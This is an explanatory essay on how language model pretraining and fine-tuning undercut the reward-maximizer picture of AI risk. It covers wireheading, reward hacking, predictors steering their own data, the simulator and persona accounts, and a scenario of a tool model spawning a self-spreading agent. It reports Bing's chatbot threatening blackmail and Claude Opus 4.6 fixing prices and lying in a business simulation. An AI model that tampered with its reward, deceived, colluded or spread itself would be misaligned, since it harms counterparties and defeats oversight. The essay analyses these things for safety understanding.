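# How language model training undercut the reward-maximizer picture of advanced AI

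## The reward-maximizer picture and how language models are trained

A reward maximizer is a system that chooses whatever it expects to bring it the most reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Much of the writing on AI risk before 2020 assumed that advanced AI would take this form. The assumption came from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. In the 2010s, reinforcement learning produced programs that beat the best human players at the board game Go.

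Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their abilities from learning to predict text. Developers apply reinforcement learning only afterwards. Between 2020 and 2024, several authors argued that the reward-maximizer picture is therefore a bad guide to what language models are and how they might go wrong.

### Policy, action, reward and return

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, divide the world into an agent, which makes choices, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent observes the current situation and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new situation and sends back a single number, the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability that it will choose each action in each situation. A policy can be anything from a lookup table to a neural network with billions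 of adjustable weights.

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes a worked example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot's situation is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also return to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Running the battery flat earns a reward of -3, because someone then has to rescue the robot. One possible policy is to search whenever the battery is high and, when it is low, to recharge with probability 0.8 and search with probability 0.2.

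In the simplest case, the return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. A robot that collects five cans and runs flat once has a return of 5 − 3 = 2. Learning means changing the policy to raise the expected return, which here mainly involves finding out how often the gamble on a low battery succeeds.

Sutton and Barto build on what they call the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total of one numerical signal. Not everyone accepts it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among three dogmas that have shaped modern research.

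### Two meanings of "maximizer"

The word "maximizer" tends to conflate two ideas that appear in a single paragraph of the textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*. Sutton and Barto write that the agent's "sole objective" is to maximize its total reward over the long run. A few sentences later, they call the reward signal the "primary basis for altering the policy". If an action brings low reward, the policy may change to select a different action in that situation next time.

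Reward alters the policy during training. A network could implement any of an enormous number of policies, and training pushes it towards the ones that score well. For the agent's objective to literally be reward, the finished system would have to represent reward somehow, predict which action will bring the most of it, and act on that prediction.

The can-collecting robot shows that training can select a policy for its reward without producing a reward maximizer. Suppose a counter on the bin goes up by one whenever a can drops in, and the counter supplies the reward. One policy seeks cans, and another, the reward maximizer, seeks whatever makes the counter go up. As long as only cans move the counter, both policies behave the same way and earn the same return, so training doesn't favor either. They differ once the robot finds that it can push the counter forward with its gripper. The can-seeking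 robot keeps collecting cans, while the counter-seeking robot stops and pushes the counter instead.

Sutton and Barto had little need for this distinction. Because reward defines the task, their framework places its computation outside the agent and beyond the agent's power to change at will. The distinction starts to matter once a system is capable enough to tamper with its reward, which is the case writers on AI risk had in mind.

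### The early picture

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, called reinforcement learning the "most promising framework" then available for controlling generally intelligent agents. Its attraction was ease of use: a person could steer such an agent just by handing out reward in proportion to their satisfaction. They then explained why the method would fail. Their agent has beliefs about which state of the world each action would lead to, and about the reward it would observe in that state. It takes the action with the highest expected reward:

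value of action *a* = sum over states *s* and rewards *r* of: P(*s* given *a*) × P(*r* given *s*) × *r*

Suppose this agent plays chess for a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, and estimates that it has a 70% chance of winning and a 30% chance of losing. Playing on has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Altering its own sensors so that they always report a win, which researchers call wireheading, has an expected reward of nearly 1. An agent of middling ability tries to win because it never thinks of altering its sensors, but a sufficiently intelligent one does think of it and goes ahead, because it maximizes expected reward.

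Another strand of the literature did not involve a reward signal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned about agents with a final goal, regardless of where the goal came from. Bostrom (2012) argued that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal can be, and that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would still pursue similar intermediate ones. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) worked with a utility-maximizing agent, which scores possible worlds and acts to bring about the highest-scoring ones.

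Everitt and Hutter compared the two designs. A utility maximizer has no reason to tamper with its sensors, because a false reading doesn't change the chessboard. But somebody has to write the scoring function by hand. Bostrom gave the example of a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and has to express happiness in computer code.

So the early picture was not only about reward, and an argument against reward maximizers does not automatically rule out Bostrom's agents. But both designs have a single, fixed objective, and the agent calculates all of its behaviour from it. Reinforcement learning looked like the practical way to build such an agent.

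### Why it was a reasonable bet

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) drew on results from the preceding years. All four researchers worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and one of them, Sutton, had co-written the textbook. Their main example was AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose reward was 0 until the last move of a game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that signal it learned openings, tactics and a sense of how to balance influence and territory in Go. Earlier Go researchers had treated these abilities as separate problems and had great trouble combining them. The same algorithm also learned chess and shogi. Other agents, trained only on the score in Atari video games, learned, to some extent, to recognize objects and navigate.

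Learning from examples seemed likely to produce less capable systems than learning from reward. Sutton and Barto pointed out that it is often impractical to collect examples of correct behaviour for every situation an agent might meet. Silver and colleagues doubted that modelling text could by itself produce the full range of linguistic abilities. They also expected learning from a fixed body of data to be enough only for problems already largely solved in that data.

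The failures of reinforcement learning also fitted the picture. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gave the example of a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, in the hope that it would explore. The robot soon discovers that driving in circles is optimal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described one of the company's own experiments with a boat-racing game, in which a badly specified reward led the agent to subvert its environment. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for scoring well in a way the designers did not intend.

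None of this evidence establishes what a trained system is trying to achieve. The robot that drives in circles may have only a tendency to turn, which training strengthened because turning scored well. AlphaZero comes closer to the definition of a reward maximizer, since it looks ahead and favours moves that it predicts will lead to a win. But it chooses only among the game's legal moves, which do not include tampering with the result.

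The results of the 2010s therefore show that reward can strongly shape what a system learns. They are much weaker evidence on whether training by reward produces reward maximizers. The theoretical work could not settle that question, because Everitt and Hutter's agent maximizes reward by definition, through a calculation they wrote into it. A network that learns by trial and error has no such calculation written into it, and may or may not learn to perform one. Sutton and Barto make a related distinction between methods that plan with a model of the environment and "model-free" methods, which they describe as almost the opposite of planning.

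Four predictions went with the picture:

1. A capable agent would seize control of its reward signal, as Ring and Orseau argued in 2011 and as Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argued again a decade later.
2. General ability would come from agents that learn to maximize reward, which is the conjecture of Silver and colleagues.
3. Machines would act on a goal as written and not on the wish behind it, so that, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want" (Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*).
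4. Training would leave a system with one fixed goal, which it would pursue in every setting.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers build a language model in a different order, starting with pretraining, which was by far the largest stage for the models of 2020 to 2024. A program splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of this text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the network's weights so that the token that actually came next gets a somewhat higher probability.

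The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the true token. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the error at that point is 1.61. At a probability of 0.9, it is 0.11. Knowing grammar, facts, writing styles and the steps of an argument helps reduce the error, so over billions of tokens the network learns a good deal of each. The network produced by this training is called the base model.

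Pretraining doesn't use reward. The training program supplies the right answer at every position, whatever the network guessed, and the guess doesn't affect the text that comes next. Pretraining therefore never favours a guess for its effects on the world. In reinforcement learning, the agent gets only a score for what it did and isn't told what it should have done. Its actions also affect which situations it meets next.

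A base model has never received a reward, but it can still serve as a policy in the reinforcement learning sense. The text so far is the situation, and the next token is the action. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Fine-tuning is further training of the base model, usually on far less data. The network can continue learning to predict text, this time from answers that people wrote as good examples. Fine-tuning can also use reward. The model writes an answer, and a grader, which can be any scoring process, gives it a number. The training program then makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a second network trained on people's comparisons of answers.

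In the usual setup, the reward score updates the language model's weights, but the model never receives the score as input. It therefore differs from an agent that observes its reward and plans to get more. However, unlike Atari agents, a base model has been trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. It could in principle predict what its grader will reward and write accordingly.

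### Measuring how far tuning moves a model

Whether reward adjusts a model lightly or heavily is partly a matter of measurement, and the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write *P* for the tuned model's probabilities and *Q* for the base model's. The divergence of tuned from base is:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = sum over all words *x* of *P*(*x*) × ln( *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*) )

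To calculate the divergence, one divides each word's probability under the tuned model by its probability under the base model and takes the logarithm of the result. One then averages these logarithms, weighting each word by how often the tuned model uses it. The divergence is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose a base model gives each of two words a probability of 0.5, and tuning changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence of the tuned distribution from the base distribution is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats.

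If tuning had gone all the way, so that the model always used the favoured word, the divergence would have been ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If that word had started with a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence would have been ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. If the base model gave a word zero probability, any use of it by the tuned model makes the divergence infinite. The divergence is therefore much larger when tuning promotes behaviour that was rare or absent in the base model than when it changes the emphasis among things the base model already did.

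The order of the two distributions matters as well. The divergence of base from tuned, in the same example, is about 0.51 nats.

Divergence also adds up over a text. If tuning shifts each of a hundred successive two-way choices from even odds to 0.9 and 0.1, the total divergence is about 37 nats. An adjustment that looks slight at each word can be considerable over a whole answer, so anyone who calls tuning "light" needs to say whether they mean per word or over the whole answer.

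Developers have also used the measure to restrain training. A KL penalty subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the model's divergence from the base model, so diverging further is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learning agents constrained in this way, tied to a base policy that is "purely predictive".

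That description treats a language model as an agent first and a predictor second. Writers who turned against the older picture interpret the same facts the opposite way. They argue that learning to predict text gave the model most of its abilities, and that training on reward then changed it to a limited extent. They therefore claim that "reward maximizer" is a poor description of a system trained this way.

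## GPT-3: general ability from training with no reward

The argument began with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in May 2020. OpenAI trained it only to predict text, yet it could answer trivia questions, add numbers and solve word puzzles.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes GPT-3, a network with 175 billion adjustable weights, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its kind. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training text came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from a smaller, more selective set of web pages, and the rest from books and English Wikipedia.

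Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 without further training. For most tasks, they gave the model between 10 and 100 solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and let it continue the text. This is called few-shot prompting. A list of solved sums is just another document, and its most likely continuation is the next correct answer.

| Task | GPT-3, few-shot | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 71.2% | 68.0% for a fine-tuned system that could look things up |
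| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4% | 68.0% for the previous best model |
| Analogies from the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 65.2% | 57% for the average college applicant |
| Two-digit addition | 100% | about 50% for a version with 13 billion weights |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% | under 10% for the same smaller version |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | 49.4% | 50% for guessing |

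Memorization explains little of GPT-3's success at arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17 of them. When the model got an answer wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. But its abilities were uneven. It could usually recover a word with stray punctuation between the letters, but it could almost never reverse a word's spelling.

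These scores are now outdated. Language models in 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had not yet proved and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But their training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, which GPT-3's training did not use.

GPT-3 fit poorly with the conjecture of Silver and colleagues that general ability would come from agents that learn to maximize reward, but it did not refute the conjecture, and Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, did not claim that it did. They expected pure prediction to hit limits, partly because training weights every token equally, regardless of importance. They suggested fine-tuning with reinforcement learning as one remedy, and thought that useful systems such as virtual assistants might be better understood as taking goal-directed actions.

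### The training step

Take the sentence "Rain fell all night", and treat each word as one token. The error at each position, also called the loss, is again the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave the true word:

| Text so far | True next word | Probability given | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Rain | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| Rain | fell | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Rain fell | all | 0.05 | 3.00 |
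| Rain fell all | night | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The total loss is 12.90, or about 3.22 per word. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the total is also the negative logarithm of 0.0000025, the probability the network gave the whole sentence.

Researchers often convert the average loss into a figure called perplexity, which here is *e* to the power 3.22, or about 25. On average, the network's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 25 equally likely words. On a standard collection of older text, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, while the previous record was 35.8.

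The training program then calculates how to reduce the loss. The network produces a raw score for each word, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is *p* − 1 for the true word and *p* for every other word, where *p* is the probability the network gave that word. If the true word, "night", had a probability of 0.5 and "day" had 0.3, the program pushes the score for "night" up with a strength of 0.5 and the score for "day" down with a strength of 0.3. To do this, it works backward through the network to calculate how each weight affects the scores, then changes the weights slightly. For GPT-3, a single step combined the results from about 3.2 million tokens.

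### The missing incentive over consequences

The calculation uses only the network's probabilities and the words already in the text. Even if the network had given "stopped" a higher probability than "fell" as the second word, the next input would still have been "Rain fell", because the program reads it from the text. The can-collecting robot's actions, by contrast, can affect what happens to it next. If it searches for cans on a low battery, it may spend the next step waiting for rescue.

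During pretraining, the network's guesses never enter the text it predicts, so it can't improve its score by making that text more predictable. If a predictor were instead rewarded for correctly predicting its own writing, it could write "the the the" forever and score perfectly.

The loss is also lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Suppose that "Rain fell all" continues with "night" 60% of the time and "day" 40% of the time. A network that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.67, while one that assigns 90% to "night" and 10% to "day" has an average loss of 0.98. If the network instead earned a reward of 1 for each correct guess, the best policy would be to guess "night" every time.

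All of this concerns what training selects for. A network could still have a goal of its own that happens to produce good predictions, just as a robot that seeks the counter and a robot that seeks cans can earn the same return. Pretraining on fixed text gives such a goal no advantage, but doesn't rule it out.

### Reactions in 2019 and 2020

Some people had noticed before GPT-3 that language models didn't fit the older picture. In *Implications of GPT-2*, a short post about GPT-3's predecessor, Gurkenglas (2019) called language models "a source of superintelligence that doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers". The pseudonymous author imagined a future version that could write one side of a conversation well enough to pass for a person. People could then use it to simulate AI safety researchers and have them work on making AI safe.

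A commenter worried that a very capable network might aim for a perfect score on its current prediction and so produce output that led people to run it many more times on easy inputs. The reply was that a network's predictions don't affect which training cases it gets next, so this habit would only raise its loss. The commenter eventually reclassified the worry as one about "inner optimizers", meaning goals that arise inside a network but differ from what its training scores.

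The same commenter doubted that GPT-2 could solve simple formal problems, such as sorting a short list of numbers, unless it had seen very similar ones. Someone later replied with a link to GPT-3's arithmetic results.

In 2020, the philosopher David Chalmers made a similar observation about GPT-3 in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a set of short essays edited by Annette Zimmermann. He wrote that earlier systems had done well in specialized domains such as games, whereas GPT-3 showed hints of general intelligence. Yet he thought it did not look much like an agent and was more like "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents", or an engine that could drive them.

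Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example in the same collection. If the text begins with Sarah, who likes science, GPT-3 continues as Sarah and speaks well of science. If it begins with Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, GPT-3 continues as Bob and speaks badly of it. Askell attributed this to the many different people who had written the training text. Other writers later developed this idea into the account of language models as simulators.

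Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 seemed to have no goals or preferences "beyond completing text". Taken literally, this means GPT-3 could want to complete text, which would give it reason to seek easier text and to avoid being switched off. Its training gives no particular support for that reading, because it never favoured an output for leading to easier text or preventing a shutdown.

### Prediction can demand more than human ability

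Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, pointed out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He argued that a model trained on human writing therefore won't necessarily be a kind of average human, with human limits.

A web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer picks 101 and 113, multiplies them and writes "11413 = 101 × 113". A network that has read only "11413 =" has to find the factors to predict what follows. No known method lets an ordinary computer efficiently factor the product of two large primes, though multiplying them is easy.

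More natural text has the same property. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper well would require knowing how the experiment came out. And a mind that can predict exactly which mistakes a person will make need not be as error-prone as that person. Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being human, and that it would be surprising if models learned to solve it by thinking as humans do.

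Measurements support part of this. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token in passages of web text. The participants were right 29% of the time and GPT-3 56%. Even a model with 125 million weights beat every participant. Unfamiliar tokens may have handicapped the people, since the gap narrowed considerably when the comparison covered only whole words. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that current models predict upcoming words much better than human readers, and that as models have improved at prediction, they have become less useful for explaining how people read. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that good predictors need not work as humans do.

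One of the main replies from commenters on Yudkowsky's post was that a task's difficulty does not tell us how well a particular system will do it. GPT-3, for example, beat people at predicting web text but could not tell whether two sentences used a word in the same sense. Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading of the argument, that training continues to favour improvement after a model reaches human level. That claim is sound, and it is enough to refute the idea that human level is a built-in ceiling.

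The other reply was that the title describes what the trained models are, while the argument describes only their training task. Scott Alexander (2026) makes the related point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that a human is a predictor of the next sensation at the level where an AI is a next-token predictor. The same caution against equating a system with its training task applies to systems trained on reward.

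Yudkowsky's argument therefore matters more for how capable a predictor might become than for what it would try to do. A network that learned to factor large numbers would be a remarkable and possibly dangerous tool, but it could factor a number to predict the next token without having any preference about what happens afterwards.

### When a model's output becomes training data

The argument about consequences assumes that the training text is fixed. This is true within a single pretraining run, but not necessarily from one model to the next. People publish what language models write, and developers collect the web again to train later models, so one model's output can change what its successor has to predict.

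Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey the mathematics of predictions that influence their own targets. They separate two ways for a model to reach a low loss. Learning means fitting the data as they stand, and steering means shifting the data towards something easier to predict:

loss after release = loss on current data + (loss on the data the model brings about − loss on current data)

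The term in brackets measures the effect of steering.

Suppose an email program suggests how to sign off. Half of its users accept its suggestion, and the other half write "Thanks" 60% of the time and "Regards" 40%. If the program's model gives "Thanks" a probability of *p* and suggests it at that rate, the share of emails ending in "Thanks" will be 0.5*p* + 0.3.

With *p* = 0.6, the share is also 0.6, and the average loss is 0.67. With *p* = 0.8, the share is only 0.7, so the forecast is wrong, but the average loss falls to 0.64 because sign-offs have become more uniform. A model that cared about its long-run loss would therefore choose to steer.

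Ordinary retraining does not. Each new model fits the emails written under the previous one, so a model that starts at 0.8 is followed by one at 0.7, then 0.65, then 0.625, and the sequence settles at 0.6. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this a stable point, where the model is the best fit to the data it brings about, even though a different model might achieve a lower loss on the data that it would bring about. Perdomo and colleagues proved in *Performative Prediction* (2020) that retraining converges to a stable point if the model's influence on the data is weak enough and the loss is suitably curved. The losses of large neural networks are not curved in this way, so the theorem does not apply to language models.

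Stable points can also be bad. If every user accepted the suggestion, any value of *p* would reproduce itself, and the first model's habits would persist indefinitely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. So a model can have a large effect on the world without any pressure to seek it.

Steering becomes a more serious possibility when models are selected by their results over time. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a program that predicts two random numbers, each zero on average. The best immediate forecast is zero for both, but a forecast above 0.5 for one of them makes the other exactly zero at the next step, and so easier to predict.

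Models trained only by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights used in pretraining, almost never learned this trick. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained many copies in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. With large populations, the copies often learned the trick. Each weight adjustment was based only on the current error, but copies that had made their own future easier scored better and were duplicated more often.

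Moving the copies between environments nearly eliminated the behaviour in this test, because the benefit went to the next copy placed in the environment. This remedy did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation.

These were very small systems, but developers of language models also compare versions and keep the ones that do best. Steering users gives a version no advantage if developers compare versions on a fixed archive, but it can if they compare how well the versions predict users whom those same versions have already influenced. In that case there is again an incentive to influence outcomes, even though no one added a reward.

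## The simulator account: one network, many characters

Chalmers's chameleon and Askell's example of Sarah and Bob both distinguish a language model from the characters it writes. In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus developed this distinction into a general account in the essay *Simulators*. Janus calls the predictive network a simulator and calls the characters and processes in its text simulacra (singular simulacrum).

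Writers on AI risk had thought hard about where increasingly powerful reinforcement learning would lead. Janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, noticed that hardly anyone had asked where increasingly powerful prediction would lead. Janus's essay "Simulators" uses "GPT" to mean any network of GPT-3's general type trained to predict the next token, however capable it becomes.

### Why the older categories fit badly

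Bostrom had sorted advanced AI into types such as tools and question-answering oracles. Janus considered whether GPT fit these types or two other familiar categories, agents and imitators.

An agent takes open-ended actions in pursuit of an objective. Given a prompt about a desperate smuggler, GPT-3 could write like an agent, working out whom to contact and whom to bribe. But the smuggler disappeared when the scene changed, and another prompt could produce a character with the opposite aims. Some users suggested that GPT was an agent that only wanted to play roles. Janus thought there was no evidence of such an agent behind the characters, and compared the idea to describing physics as an agent that cares about obeying the laws of physics.

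GPT differs from an oracle, which tries to give true answers, because its training favours realistic text, including people's mistakes. GPT may therefore follow a question with a wrong answer, another question or the rest of a short story. This also makes its abilities hard to test. Janus pointed to a case in which rewording a list-sorting task as Python code raised GPT-3's accuracy by 400%, which showed that the first score had depended on the prompt as much as on the network.

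A tool such as Google Maps does one specific job. GPT can draft an essay or write a program, but its developers did not train it specifically for either.

The imitator comes closest to describing GPT. In behaviour cloning, a system learns to copy the recorded behaviour of a demonstrator, usually a single one, and people tend to assume that the copy can do no more than the original. But GPT learns from text written by a vast number of demonstrators, and most of the prompts people give it never appeared in that text. A user can describe a combination of person, room and predicament that no author ever wrote, and GPT will continue from there.

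### Simulator and simulacra

Janus's alternative begins with the loop that generates text one token at a time. Janus compares the text to the state of a small world, and the network to the law of physics that determines what may come next. Physical laws are the same everywhere and at all times, but the things that evolve under them differ enormously, and some, such as animals, have goals.

A wrong answer from GPT may reflect the character giving it rather than the ability of the underlying network. Janus compared the network to the laws of physics. One student can fail an exam and another can pass it under the same laws, so a failure reflects on the student and not on physics. Janus acknowledged that the comparison has limits. The laws of physics don't contain the answers to the exam, whereas GPT's weights store a great deal of knowledge. A page of text also leaves most of its situation unstated,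 so the network has to infer the rest from the text.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example of one network handling two opposed characters. They had the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference.

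Suppose the network also writes Linda's email and David's letter. A good predictor would make Linda's case as well as she can in the email, and subtly damage that case in the letter. A network trying to get Linda the job would instead write a glowing letter from David, and one trying to get David the job would write a clumsy email from Linda.

The network might give a lukewarm letter a probability of 0.8 and a glowing one 0.2. If we changed one earlier sentence so that David owed Linda his career, the probabilities might become 0.1 and 0.9. This would change David's goal but not the network's weights.

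Whether "it" has a goal therefore depends on what "it" refers to. Linda has one goal, David has another, and the network's output serves both. One could still say the network's goal is to continue the text plausibly, but that goal doesn't favour either candidate. The example doesn't rule out a hidden goal inside the network, but it does mean that a goal expressed in the text is poor evidence of one.

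### The prediction orthogonality thesis

Janus generalized this point as the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any objective, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. The thesis adapts Bostrom's claim about intelligence and final goals, and also assumes that agents are predictable in principle.

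The network's ability sets only an upper limit on a character's ability. If the record of a chess game looks like a beginner's, a strong predictor should give the beginner's next blunder a high probability. Improving the predictor makes its imitation of the beginner more accurate, so the simulated beginner still plays badly.

In janus's view, reinforcement learning usually produces a policy that coincides with the "effective agent", meaning the thing whose aims explain the behaviour. AlphaZero's training pushed its policy towards winning, which was also the player's aim on the board, so more training produced a stronger agent. GPT's training pushes the network towards accurate prediction, while its characters pursue whatever their stories call for. With a lower loss, GPT may write a more convincing villain who still makes the careless mistake that ruins his plan.

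Even if this is right about reinforcement learning, it doesn't make the effective agent a reward maximizer. The robot that seeks cans and the robot that seeks the counter are each a single agent with a goal built into its weights. Janus's contrast is therefore most relevant to the early picture's fourth prediction, that training would leave a system with one fixed goal in every setting. In a base model, much of the goal comes from the prompt, and pretraining gives the network no incentive to control its prompts. GPT also doesn't appear to resist the end of a scene, though that ends every agent in it. Janus added that a simulated character might resist if it knew what was happening.

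### How much the word "simulator" claims

A reviewer on LessWrong, the forum where it was published, later said the essay's core thesis was wrong. A simulator in the usual sense predicts a system's behavior by stepping it forward from one moment to the next, and the reviewer doubted that GPT works this way.

One of the reviewer's examples was a web page that lists a hash (a scrambled code computed from a piece of text) followed by the text itself. It is much like Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors. Replaying the writer's thoughts doesn't help predict the text, because the writer started with the text and computed the hash from it. The network would have to work out the text from the hash. The reviewer thought that much of what GPT does with arithmetic and factual questions is also ordinary problem-solving.

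Defenders replied that the network simulates text. It supplies the rule for adding each token, and it doesn't need to contain a miniature Earth to do that. One defender likened language models to GraphCast, DeepMind's weather forecasting model. Conventional weather models divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate the physics of each, whereas GraphCast learns regularities from past weather and skips most of that calculation.

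The reply defends the account by narrowing its claim. If "simulator" describes only how text unfolds, we can't infer from the word how the network arrives at its predictions, or that it does no planning of its own. The distinction between a network and its characters still holds, and the example of Linda and David relies only on that distinction.

### Harmful agents from a network without goals

A network could lack goals and still be dangerous. Veedrac argued this in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay that janus cites. Veedrac imagines a very capable language model with no wants and no memory from one use to the next. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model writes a short program.

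The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code it returns. The model produced the program because it was a good answer, not because the model wanted to become an agent. Once it runs, however, the program is a simple agent with a goal. Veedrac imagines it then coordinating its many calls to the model, rewriting itself and spreading to other computers.

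The first step is easy to believe, since an ordinary programmer could write that program. The later steps are more speculative. By assumption, the model can manage only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time, and Veedrac concedes that errors might accumulate and crash the whole system. A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* also objected that agency and optimization power are not independent under any reasonable definition of the two. But the example survives this objection, because the model and the program together are an agent even though the model alone may not be.

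In the story's main version, the user reads the program and declines to run it. Developers now routinely run language models in such loops, with tools that act on the results. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues mention, Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to cut its costs, and the other parties would have been no better off if the lies were attributed to a character.

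### Role play and the under-written assistant

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), published in *Nature* that November, brought janus's idea to a wider scientific audience. It suggested treating a chatbot as playing a role, more like an improviser than an actor with a script, so that people could use words such as "believes" and "wants" about chatbots without meaning them literally.

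"Role Play with Large Language Models" illustrates the difference between a person and a chatbot with the game of 20 questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot that keeps no hidden notes doesn't have to pick one, as long as its answers are consistent with its earlier ones. Suppose it has said that the object is an animal, smaller than a cat and common as a pet. When the player gives up, the chatbot may say it was a hamster. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may say it was a goldfish.

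Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character works in the same way. At any moment, many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out. This helps explain the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023, when users reported that it had threatened blackmail and declared its love. Fiction is full of rejected lovers and of AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, and a conversation can lead a chatbot to play either. On this account, the network is "role-play all the way down" and has no true self for such outbursts to expose.

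That last claim is stronger than the evidence for it. The game shows that a chatbot need not have chosen an object, but it cannot show that nothing in the network persists from one role to another. *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, a later philosophical article, treats role play mainly as an aid to interpretation, much as a reader can follow a novel without believing that its characters have minds. Shanahan and colleagues also concede that once a chatbot can send emails, the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot".

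Their paper deals mainly with base models. In *the void* (2025), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked who the character is in a finished product such as ChatGPT. A network writing as Barack Obama has a great deal of text to draw on, but there was almost none for the helpful AI assistant because it did not yet exist. *Signifier flotation devices* (2025), a blog post inspired by the essay, traces modern chatbots back to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Askell and colleagues had produced an assistant by giving a base model fourteen sample conversations, which it then continued in the same manner.

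Nostalgebraist argues that this left the assistant badly under-described, and that models fill in the rest from whatever they can find, including what people write about AI. In a comment under *the void*, nostalgebraist proposed that developers write a full character, with helpfulness as one trait among many. The proposal also calls for developers to be honest with the character and explain that it is a persona running on a language model, somewhat as software runs on hardware.

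If models do fill the gap from existing text, stories about treacherous AI could help to make AI treacherous. One commenter on *the void* argued that many possible characters would behave well throughout training, including some that are only pretending, and that the surrounding text could influence which of them the model ends up with. Another commenter, evhub, agreed with almost everything in nostalgebraist's essay but doubted that discussing future alignment problems has a substantial effect. Marks and colleagues report that Tice and colleagues have since found that adding more descriptions of malign AI behaviour to pretraining text made the resulting assistants behave worse, and that adding benign descriptions made them behave better. So such text can affect how models behave, although the experiment increased it deliberately and didn't measure the effect of ordinary public discussion.

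### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, from Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic, is the most developed version of the account so far, though they don't claim the underlying idea is new. They hold that a network learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training, meaning all later training, then refines one persona, called the Assistant. Users mainly interact with this character, and its traits explain much of the whole system's behavior.

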